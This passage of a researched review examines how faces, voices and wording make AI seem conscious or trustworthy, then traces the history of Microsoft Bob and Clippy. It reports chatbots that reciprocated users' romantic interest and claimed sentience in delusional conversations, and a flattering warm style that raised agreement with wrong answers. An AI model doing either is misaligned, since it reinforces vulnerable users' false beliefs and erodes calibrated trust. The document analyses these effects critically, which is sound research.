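Some later work supports the explanation. In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described new robots to participants. Robots that could feel seemed eerier to them than robots that could plan, which in turn seemed eerier than robots without a mind. Gray and Wegner had not detected this second difference for their supercomputer. Grundke (2024) lists studies in which smart speakers and self-driving cars with human-like mental abilities seemed eerie to people. In an experiment described in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), empathic virtual characters seemed eerier to people who believed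 that an AI controlled them than to people who believed that a human did.

Other results count against the idea that robots seem eerie because people think they can feel. In *Robots with Display Screens*, people credited a robot with more mind when its screen showed a more human-like face, but their ratings of its capacity to feel did not correlate with how eerie they found it. They were asked about pain, pleasure and consciousness, whereas Gray and Wegner had asked about pain and fear, so fear may explain some of the original effect. Wang and Rochat (2020) link the uncanniness of android faces to how alive they seem from one moment to the next.

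Jang and colleagues also mention an analysis of many earlier experiments, in which a machine's appearance often affected how eerie it seemed more than descriptions of its feelings did. Descriptions had a negligible effect when people could also see the machine. Ratajczyk likewise concluded from virtual reality experiments that appearance mattered more than mind. Gray and Wegner's account therefore seems to fit a chatbot, which people know mainly through words, better than a robot standing in front of them.

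### How many people think chatbots are conscious

In a survey published in April 2024, which later studies use as a baseline, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% attributed some possibility of consciousness to it. More frequent users gave higher ratings.

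Colombatto's statement in the University of Waterloo's announcement that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality" is too strong. The 67% included anyone who gave a rating above 1, so it shows that most people did not rule consciousness out, not that they believed in it. In a follow-up by Colombatto and colleagues that used the same scale, 57% of the 410 participants answered above 1, but half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or less.

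By the follow-up in the summer of 2024, 13 months after the first survey, the share of people who attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT had fallen by ten percentage points. The follow-up also included a quiz in which participants received advice they believed came from ChatGPT. The quiz probably does not explain the fall, because people who took it before rating ChatGPT gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings than those who took it afterwards. Both surveys predate today's much more capable models, so neither figure is a good guide to current opinion.

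A Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used the same kind of scale and found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. The figure is much lower when people are asked directly. The review *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which around 20% of American adults judged that sentient AI already exists. It also reports that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

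Belief that an AI is sentient is stronger among people who use one as a companion. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, a companion app, gave their chatbot an average sentience rating of 5.43, against 2.14 among ChatGPT users. The difference is large (*d* = 1.09), but people choose which app to use, so Replika's design may encourage the belief, or the app may attract people who already lean towards it.

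### Whether the face, the voice or the wording does most

Wording alone can make a chatbot seem conscious. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) surveyed 123 people about features of chatbot text. According to the summary in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a chatbot seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, while apparent knowledge mattered less. The same feature could raise one person's rating and lower another's. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports similar effects for emotional tone, references to the chatbot's own past and remarks such as "I might be wrong".

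Jang and colleagues varied a chatbot's picture and its wording in the same experiment. They asked 193 Korean students to complete a scripted session with an AI counsellor, which had either a photo of a woman or a picture of a faceless device. In the three versions of the wording, the counsellor stated facts about a problem such as academic stress, retold a hurtful experience someone else had described to it, or presented that experience as its own.

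In a separate test, 41 people rated the counsellor's capacity to feel at 3.24 for the facts, 3.78 for the retold experience and 4.34 for the personal one. In the main experiment, wording had a medium effect on how natural, lifelike and conscious the counsellor seemed (partial eta squared of 0.09). The picture had a smaller effect (0.04) and, unexpectedly, the counsellor scored higher with the faceless picture. Perhaps a photo of a real woman beside a scripted chat made the counsellor's non-human qualities more noticeable.

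The picture also affected how close the students felt to the counsellor. Students who saw the faceless device felt closest when the counsellor retold someone else's experience (4.21 out of 7, against 3.25 when it gave facts) and less close when it claimed the experience as its own. Jang and colleagues compare this pattern to an uncanny valley in conversation. With the woman's photo, students generally felt closer as the counsellor revealed more.

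That pattern needs to be replicated. The researchers removed 21 participants, all from the group where the pattern peaks, because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short period and differed from the rest. The stories also differed in plausibility. A counselling program could well have heard about someone's painful experience but could hardly have lived through one, so the students may have objected to a false story rather than to deep emotion.

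The evidence on voices is mostly indirect. In 2016 the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley asked people to guess whether a human or a computer had written a script. People guessed a human more often when they heard someone speak the words than when they read them. Watching a silent, subtitled video of a person performing the script did not have this effect, and neither did hearing it in a voice without natural changes of pace and intonation. A natural voice therefore did more than a visible person to suggest a human mind, although guessing who wrote a script is not the same as thinking that a machine can feel.

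None of these experiments varied face, voice and wording together, so they don't show which of the three matters most. For a robot that barely speaks, such as Kaspar, the face has a clear effect. For a chatbot, the evidence points to wording. Kadambi and colleagues, for example, found that warm replies made a text-only chatbot seem more human.

### When an attribution is misplaced

The bank can switch between the face and the orb without altering the model that writes the answers, so the switch does not change whether the assistant has experiences. The face is therefore no evidence about the assistant's inner states, and a belief based on the face is badly founded even if it is true.

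*AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from what leads people to say that it is. The cues that influence their judgement need not be the properties that would produce experience under any given theory of consciousness.

A chatbot's words are harder to judge as evidence of a mind than its face, because the model itself produces them. But models learn to write from text by people who have feelings, and developers can train or instruct a model to express or deny feelings. A chatbot's statement that it is sad, or that it feels nothing, is therefore weak evidence of whether it has feelings.

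People who talk about a chatbot's mind may not believe it has one. A customer who says that the assistant "understands" might mean this literally, be speaking loosely or be playing along. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that the same words can reflect different states of mind, and argues that many of these, though not all, leave the user open to blame for poor reasoning. The worry goes back to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum saw users credit the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding, which he later called "powerful delusional thinking".

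The same paper reports that experts widely believe either that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive. In a book also called *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts do not know whether AI systems will be conscious, and that consciousness in near-term AI may be impossible but is not obviously so.

If people see a mind in a machine that has none, Schwitzgebel warns, they might sacrifice human interests for something that has no interests, or put artificial "lovers" and "children" before human ones. If they overlook a mind that does exist, they could mistreat something that suffers, perhaps in enormous numbers of copies. Designing a machine to look like a plain tool makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

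### What follows when people see a mind

The effect on moral concern has the clearest experimental support. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* describes experiments in which people could give money to a bot, or hand it money hoping it would return some. In one experiment, the researchers varied the bot's picture from very machine-like to very human-like, and in another they described its capacities in words. People gave more to bots that seemed able to feel, and put more trust in bots that seemed able to think and act. This lends some support to the worry about tool-like designs, since people would presumably show less concern for an AI that looked incapable of feeling, even if it could feel.

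People can also be quicker to help a robot that seems more agentic. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes a laboratory study in which a robot served food to 48 people while they watched a film, then asked them to help tidy the room. Most people helped, and those who rated the robot as more agentic did so sooner. But participants rated the robot themselves, so a general liking for robots could explain both the higher ratings and the quicker help.

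The evidence on attachment varies in quality. Jang and colleagues' scripts made people feel closer to a counsellor, as did the warmer replies in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, but feeling closer during a short study is much weaker than dependence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes more extreme cases, in which every user treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed a romantic or platonic bond with it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The study shows how a chatbot can reinforce a belief, but it included only people whose beliefs had already become delusional, so it cannot show how common such cases are or that the chatbot caused them.

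There is also some evidence that human-like machines lead people to disclose secrets. Jang and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot that talked about itself encouraged users to share deeper thoughts and feelings over time. In another study, a robot's disclosures made people like it more or less, depending on how intimate the exchange was. Both studies concern what a machine says about itself, so they do not show that a face draws out secrets. Kadambi and colleagues point out that a user who confides in an AI "friend" is giving information to a company.

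The 2007 survey linked agency to punishment, which suggests that people might blame a machine that seems to have agency, but only one of the survey's 13 characters was a robot. *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (Joo, 2024) tested the idea more directly and found that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing when they saw more mind in it. This does not by itself mean that the maker escapes blame. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists distorted judgements of responsibility among the concerns about human-like AI, along with emotional dependence and misuse of personal data, but does not test them.

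### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

In the August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that there was no evidence that existing AI was conscious. But he argued that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious, using only existing technology and some that would mature within two or three years. Its features would include fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its own experience, and the ability to set goals and act on them.

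Suleyman mainly feared that many people would believe in the illusion and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which would divide society and draw attention away from humans and animals. He therefore asked companies not to claim or suggest that their AI is conscious. He also wanted systems that do not profess shame, jealousy or a wish to live, and that sometimes remind users that they are talking to an AI. Almost none of the ingredients he lists for the illusion concern a face, which is consistent with the evidence that wording matters most for chatbots. Whether a company follows his advice therefore does not depend on whether its AI appears as an avatar or an orb.

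The surveys partly support the prediction. Many people already won't rule out consciousness in chatbots, but the share of Americans who say this fell between 2023 and 2024. Few respondents gave the confident answers that a campaign for AI citizenship would need. Future systems with longer memories and richer personalities could change that, as Suleyman expects.

Critics objected most to the essay's claim that research on AI welfare is premature and dangerous. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a group that studies AI welfare, replied that researchers can protect users from delusion while also investigating whether models have interests. In the same month, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case models have welfare.

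A second objection is that Suleyman's remedy could hide evidence of feeling. If developers train every model to avoid signs of feeling, a model that did feel something would give the same answers as one that did not, and the public would probably dismiss both. Suleyman assumes that the systems have no inner experience, but Schwitzgebel says nobody knows whether they do.

In 2025, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed a different rule, the emotional alignment design policy. Under it, an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. If a mortgage assistant feels nothing, giving it a pleading face would be a mistake under this rule, as it would be for Suleyman. But the rule would also forbid a bland, tool-like design for a system that could suffer, and developers cannot be sure which design it requires while experts disagree about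 the system's capacities and moral status.

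## Does a human-like design make people trust AI too much?

Human-like design sometimes raises people's trust in AI, but few experiments have tested whether it makes people follow an AI that is wrong. In one, a warm, chatty manner made people accept a chatbot's wrong answers more often. In another, a robot's human-like appearance did not make its false statements more misleading.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

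Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A customer who distrusts the bank's mortgage assistant may still follow its advice because the branch is closed. Another may trust it completely but choose a different loan because a relative insists. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and act accordingly.

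To measure any of these, researchers must know which answers were right. Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) searched for experiments on AI advice that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Only 22 of the 729 search results met their criteria. Many other experiments count how often people agree with an AI, which shows how much they rely on it but not whether that reliance is justified.

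Higher trust is also different from over-trust, which means trusting or relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Suppose the mortgage assistant is right 95% of the time but customers think it is right only 60% of the time. If a friendly face raised their estimate to 80%, they would trust the assistant more and their estimate would be more accurate. If the assistant were right only half the time, the same increase would make their estimate less accurate. A questionnaire that measures only how much people trust the assistant would show the same rise in both cases.

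### How the same design can help or harm

Whether a human-like design helps customers depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that customers who see an orb accept 80% of the assistant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. When the assistant has a human face and a friendly manner, they accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Customers who don't accept an answer work out their own and are right half the time.

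If the assistant is right with probability *p*, and customers accept a share *a*<sub>R</sub> of its right answers and *a*<sub>W</sub> of its wrong ones, the share of customers who end up with the right answer is:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\left[a_R + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a_R)\right] + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a_W)$$

With the orb and an assistant that is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The other cases work the same way:

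| | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Orb** | 78% | 60% |
| **Face and friendly manner** | 80% | About 54% |

With these numbers, the face helps customers slightly if the assistant is right more than about 73% of the time and harms them if it is right less often.

Over-reliance doubles in both columns, because customers accept 80% of wrong answers instead of 40%. They also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15. Accuracy still rises in the first column because accepting nearly every answer works fairly well when most are right. A bank that measured only average accuracy would miss both problems. It would also miss how much harm each mistake does, which matters if the few wrong answers lead customers into loans they can't afford.

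### The claimed path from a human-like cue to harm

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe how human-like design could hurt users. Most of the report's contributors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. In their account, anthropomorphic cues encourage people to treat an assistant as a social being, which leads to trust and emotional attachment. These cues include the assistant's statements about its own feelings, its claims to be the user's friend, and its face, voice or name.

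The researchers then describe several harms. People may tell a trusted assistant things they would normally tell only a close friend or relative, and so give private information to a company. They may adopt the assistant's opinions or let it make their decisions, which someone could exploit to manipulate them. They may also follow inaccurate medical, legal or financial advice.

Gabriel and colleagues object to developers encouraging trust that comes from a feeling of closeness, but not to trust that matches what a system can do. For example, feeling that a mortgage assistant is a friend doesn't tell a customer whether it understands interest rates. The researchers recommend measuring what people do as well as what they report, because people may not notice that they rely on an assistant too much.

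### Early experiments on cars and advisers

The claim that human-like cues raise trust had some experimental support before modern chatbots. For *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another rode in a self-driving car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third rode in a comparable self-driving car that also had a name, a gender and a voice.

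According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, people in the third group reported more trust in the car, had calmer heart rates during an accident scenario, and blamed the car less for the accident. The heart rate result is useful because people can't easily change their heart rate to please a researcher. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says the research had a grant from General Motors and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over control.

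The experiment gave the car a name, gender and voice all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. People trusted the car more, but the experiment doesn't show whether they trusted it too much, because it did not compare their trust with how well the car drove. Staying calm in an accident helps a passenger who can do nothing, but it could be dangerous for one who needs to take the wheel.

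De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, came closer to testing over-trust with three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were more uncertain. The researchers call this "trust resilience". When they added human-like behaviour meant to repair trust, the differences between the advisers largely disappeared.

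Resilient trust is useful when a good adviser makes an occasional mistake, because people don't abandon it too soon. But these advisers kept getting worse, so people who continued to trust them were too slow to respond to a real decline. The effect may not be reliable. A later experiment with the same setup asked 60 people to guess the meanings of foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and found little evidence that trust was resilient with any of them.

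### Tests in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran a much larger test, with 3,500 people across two studies. The team did the work at Google Research, and Google researchers also contributed to the warning about human-like design that the studies tested.

In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan's place in the lower group is surprising because the researchers had suggested that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people there more open to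 human-like AI.

The researchers also asked people to explain in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. People most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked in a questionnaire. About 80% said they would prefer a more human-like AI in future.

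These answers helped the researchers to design four chatbots for the second study, which had 400 participants in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of features separately:

| | More human-like version | Less human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Human emoji, a local first name, informal language, replies of varying speed and length | Robot emoji, neutral language, quick and consistent replies |
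| **Sociability** | Warmth, empathy, follow-up questions, adapting to the user's style | Factual and focused on the task |

All four versions ran on the same model, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the chatbot with both sets of human-like features scored 0.39 points higher than the one with neither. Design alone raised the score by 0.21 points and sociability alone by 0.18. These features did not detectably change how competent, intelligent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

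To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers used a trust game with real money. Each participant started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the AI then decided how many points to return. If a participant sent *x* points and the AI returned *y*, the participant finished with:

$$\text{points kept} = (100 - x) + y, \qquad 0 \le y \le 3x$$

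Someone who sent 40 points kept 60, and the AI received 120. If the AI returned 60, the participant finished with 120 points, but if it returned nothing, the participant finished with 60. Participants did not know how the AI would decide, so sending more meant taking a greater risk.

Across all six countries, people sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots (*p* = 0.97). With about 600 people in each group, an overall difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations is unlikely. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

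The researchers measured engagement by the number and length of participants' messages in the chat logs. By these measures, people engaged more with the most human-like chatbot, but mainly because it wrote more, which led them to write more too. Longer conversations are not evidence that users trusted or enjoyed the chatbot more, though a company might welcome them.

The effects differed between countries in ways the overall averages did not show. In Brazil, human-like design increased self-reported trust, willingness to use the AI again and the sense that it would make a good friend. In Japan, the chatbot with a human-like design but a factual manner scored lower than the least human-like one on the same three measures. That version showed little warmth, so its lower scores don't mean that Japanese users disliked warmth. Perhaps its human name and emoji led people to expect more friendliness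 than it showed.

The differences between countries need replicating. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and comparing several outcomes across six countries and four chatbots produces dozens of tests, some of which will probably be statistically significant by chance. The researchers labelled these analyses exploratory. They wrote down their plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem.

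Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the idea that human-like design is inherently risky. The findings are evidence against the claim that making a chatbot seem more human always makes people trust it more. But a design can be risky even if it affects only some people. A rise in trust among Brazilian users would matter to those users even if the average across six countries did not change.

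The study also did not test over-reliance, because the chatbots gave no advice that people could wrongly follow. A friendly conversation about cooking may not predict how people respond when they ask about a mortgage or a lump they have found. The researchers acknowledge that high-stakes conversations, voices and bodies might produce different results. The chatbots also differed fairly little, since even the least human-like one ran on a model that was good at conversation.

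### Ratings of trust and actual decisions

People can rate a human-like voice as more trustworthy without following its advice more often. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people in Germany to diagnose patients from short symptom descriptions. For each patient, participants picked one of three diagnoses, heard a recommendation from an AI and then chose again. The AI agreed with them in half the cases and disagreed in the rest. Its voice was expressive in one block of cases, with audible breaths and hesitations, and flat and mechanical in the other. The wording did not depend on the voice.

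Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, and in 1.2% when it agreed. The choice of voice had no detectable effect on how often they changed it, how confident they were or how long they took. Yet they rated the expressive voice as more human-like, warmer and more trustworthy. They rated the two voices as equally competent, which may explain why they did not follow the expressive one more. In the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, trust also depended mainly on competence.

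The evidence against an effect of voice is stronger for confidence than for decisions. Hardly anyone changed a diagnosis after the AI agreed with them, so the estimate of how much the voice changed the AI's influence on decisions is very imprecise. Participants also thought both voices sounded fairly artificial, and a more convincing human voice might have had more influence.

The experiment measured reliance but not over-reliance, because the researchers did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect. The researchers had no medical training and wrote the recommendations themselves. The 45.7% may therefore include both people who corrected a mistake and people who abandoned a good answer. Still, people readily gave up their own judgement for an AI with a flat, mechanical voice.

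A similar split appeared when people compared an AI with a doctor. Sartore and Signori, in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message that recommended either breast screening or psychotherapy. For half of them it came from a human professional, and for the rest from a lifelike avatar of the same person, clearly labelled as AI. These were the average ratings on seven-point scales:

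| | Human professional | AI avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.73 | 5.08 |
| Accuracy of the message | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| Intention to comply | 4.72 | 4.82 |

The women trusted the avatar less (a medium-sized difference, *d* of about 0.5), but they were just as willing to book an appointment, look for more information or recommend the service. Sartore and Signori suggest that people pay more attention to a message than to its source when their own health is at stake. They did not test this with a less important message or ask how relevant the women found the advice.

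They also report that the avatar seemed eerier than the human, but the average eeriness score they print is lower for the avatar (4.38) than for the human (5.25). They may have scored that scale in reverse.

Sartore and Signori conclude that health services can use openly artificial avatars without making people less likely to act on health advice. Their data don't fully support this, because they measured whether people intended to book a screening, not whether they booked one. The averages are also consistent with a modest difference in intention in either direction. The experiment compared an AI with a human, rather than an AI with and without a face, so it can't show how the avatar's appearance affected people. The message was also sensible advice, so following it would not have been over-reliance.

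### Whether people notice less risk

Human-like design may also affect how much danger people see. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was not directly linked to lower perceived risk. Chen's explanation is that people can't inspect the technology, so they use their feelings about it to judge its safety.

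The headline describes human-likeness as a cause, but a survey taken at one time can't establish that. People who worry little about security may relax, enjoy the assistant and come to think of it as more human. The survey also measured perceived risk but didn't compare it with the actual risk. Some users may have started out too worried, and enjoying the assistant could have made their view more accurate.

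Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested eight versions of an AI financial adviser in an experiment with 1,256 people, most of them in the United States. Each person asked the adviser how to invest their savings. The versions combined a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, a human name ("David") or a code, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. The friendly writing style raised perceived human-likeness most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised it by 0.20 points, and the name had no detectable effect.

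None of the three cues had a detectable direct effect on trust. But people who saw the adviser as more human-like had more trust in both its ability and its good intentions. Those who thought it more capable saw less risk in following its recommendation. The link between perceived human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance.

Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces the risk people perceive. But once trust was taken into account, people who saw the adviser as more human-like perceived more risk, particularly if they knew a lot about finance. Overall, human-likeness had a slight positive correlation with perceived risk (0.10), so people who found the adviser more human did not generally feel safer about its advice.

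The cues may have affected trust too little for the experiment to detect. Perceived human-likeness was only 0.57 points higher for the most human-like version than for the most machine-like one. If the whole correlation between human-likeness and trust were causal, this difference would raise trust by only about 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations. With about 157 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. Still, the results don't support the idea that a photo and a first name make people trust a financial adviser much more.

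### Whether people follow wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured over-reliance by deliberately giving people some wrong answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot answered half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

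Some participants used a neutral chatbot. The rest used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often (*p* = 0.030). The effect on agreement with right answers was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057), and warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

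Warmth increased agreement with the chatbot almost as much when it was right as when it was wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers. It multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.9 for right answers and 2.1 for wrong ones. For someone with an even chance of agreeing, doubling the odds would raise that chance from 50% to 67%. The warm style thus seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, rather than especially vulnerable to errors. Half of the answers were right, so accepting more of those could offset some of the harm from accepting more wrong ones.

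If a warm manner changed the odds in the bank example by these estimated amounts, customers would accept about 89% of right answers instead of 80%, and 58% of wrong ones instead of 40%. Their accuracy would rise from 78% to about 80% with an assistant that was right 80% of the time, and fall from 60% to about 58% with one that was right half the time. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest less harm than the example's invented figures did.

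Being able to check the answers did not stop people from trusting the chatbot too much. Across the six questions, 82 participants consulted ordinary websites every time and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether that trust helped or hurt them depended on whether the chatbot was right.

In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis with two experiments, a robot's appearance did not affect how far false details in its witness statement misled people, even when the researcher drew attention to how much they trusted the robot. Participants watched a video of a crime, then read the statement, which supposedly came from a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. Because the robot only supplied written text, this is weak evidence about a face that talks to the user, but it fits the other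 cases in which people's feelings about a source did not determine whether they followed it.

People can also rely heavily on a wrong AI that has no face or voice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions, then discuss some of them by text with an AI that argued for a particular answer. The AI was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found the two AIs equally persuasive.

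In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Both communicated by text, and the AI may have argued better. But if people followed advice mainly because the adviser seemed human, the real humans should have had an advantage. Removing the mortgage assistant's face would therefore leave much of the risk of over-reliance. Telling customers promptly when the assistant has made a mistake would probably reduce that risk more, but a bank can't easily do this for a mortgage decision because the results take years to appear.

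### The untested parts of the path

Researchers have tested the beginning of the path that Gabriel and colleagues describe much more thoroughly than the end:

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A cue makes an AI seem more human | Experiments support it, including those by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues and Reani and colleagues |
| A cue raises trust | Mixed: higher trust in the car studied by Waytz and colleagues, but no overall effect in the six-country experiment |
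| A cue increases reliance | No detectable effect of voice in the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues |
| A cue increases acceptance of wrong answers | Yes for the warm style tested by Yazan and colleagues, no for the robot's looks in *Do not fear your robot overlords* |
| Seeming human lowers perceived risk | Correlations only, and not all in the same direction |
| Trust or attachment leads to lost privacy or manipulation | None of these experiments tested it |

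To test the effect on privacy directly, researchers could randomly give customers an orb or a face and count the personal details they disclosed. The test would have to run for weeks or months, because Gabriel and colleagues expect trust and attachment to build through repeated use. Most of the experiments described here lasted less than an hour.

The evidence on manipulation is indirect. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but a text-only chatbot can flatter people as easily as an avatar can. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that flattery changed people's minds.

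Harm from emotional attachment is harder to define and measure. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on AI companions, points out that researchers have a fairly clear standard for over-reliance on advice, but comfort after a bad day has no right answer to compare it with. Counting hours of use would not be enough, because someone would still have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. The paper therefore looks for signs of trouble in users' chat histories. Earlier studies of companion chatbots describe people putting a chatbot's needs before their own, losing sleep or neglecting schoolwork, and trying to stop and then relapsing.

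## Why do designers choose orbs, logos and non-humanoid shapes?

Critics have made six main arguments against giving AI a human figure: that the figure brings in stereotypes, makes people expect too much of the AI and trust it too much, unsettles them, misrepresents the machine and cannot suit every user. Designers may also have practical motives, such as cost. Their motives are harder to document than the critics' arguments, because companies often don't explain why they chose a logo or a glowing light. Critics developed several of the arguments in discussing two Microsoft products of the 1990s.

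### Bob and Clippy

Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, covered the usual Windows screen with a cartoon house. Users clicked on a chequebook to manage their money or a pad of paper to write a letter, and an animated guide, such as a dog, led them through each step. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, the Stanford researchers who argued that people treat computers as social actors, advised Microsoft on the design. Reeves said in a statement quoted in Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010) that they had told the company in 1992 to make the product "social and natural", because people are already good at talking to one another and reading facial expressions.

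Tandy Trower, who founded Microsoft's first interface design team, warned Bill Gates that Bob's execution was a problem. Trower (2010), in *Bob and Beyond*, recalls that many users found Bob childish and condescending. Bob was also only a thin layer over Windows, so anyone who needed a function it lacked had to return to the ordinary interface, and some people couldn't find their way back to Bob. Microsoft discontinued it in 1996.

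The company then reused Bob's code for the Office Assistant in Office 97, whose default character was an animated paperclip later known as Clippy. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, writes in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that Office had so many commands that people relied on the one colleague who had mastered it. The team wanted to build that colleague into the software. The program tracked what users did and guessed when they were stuck, but its guesses weren't good enough. Typing "Dear" and a name brought up an offer to help write a letter, and anyone who accepted faced a complicated list of options.

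Trower adds that the character blocked the whole program until new users acknowledged it, and that most of the characters danced whenever someone saved a file. Microsoft later switched Clippy off by default and removed it in Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*

Clippy's failure is weak evidence against human figures, because Clippy was a paperclip. The dog in Microsoft Bob wasn't humanoid either. People complained mainly about interruptions, useless suggestions and a patronising tone, which would be just as annoying from an orb.

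### The 1997 debate on interface agents

The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the future of interfaces at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and immediately see the result. In one of his examples, thousands of films appear as dots on a chart, and the user drags a slider to remove those that are too long.

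Maes argued that people would also need software agents, programs that learn someone's interests and act for them, because the web was too large and changeable for anyone to manage with sliders alone. One of her group's agents could sell a second-hand CD, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, while its owner did something else.

Shneiderman opposed human-like interfaces mostly because he wanted people to understand and control their software, and so take responsibility for what they did with it. He thought a human-like figure deceives users, makes the computer harder to predict and lets people blame it when something goes wrong. He also thought it takes away their sense of having done the job themselves. His list of failed products included Microsoft Bob and "chatty bank tellers".

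Maes defended software agents, but not the practice of giving them faces. She said that most agents had no human-like character and that the most successful interfaces so far kept their agents "pretty much invisible". Shneiderman replied that she had once written of agents as living entities with animated facial expressions, and welcomed what he saw as a change of mind. Maes answered that the passage described separate research on virtual characters. She agreed that people should be responsible for their agents, but saw no reason to think responsibility was a worse problem for agents than for other software.

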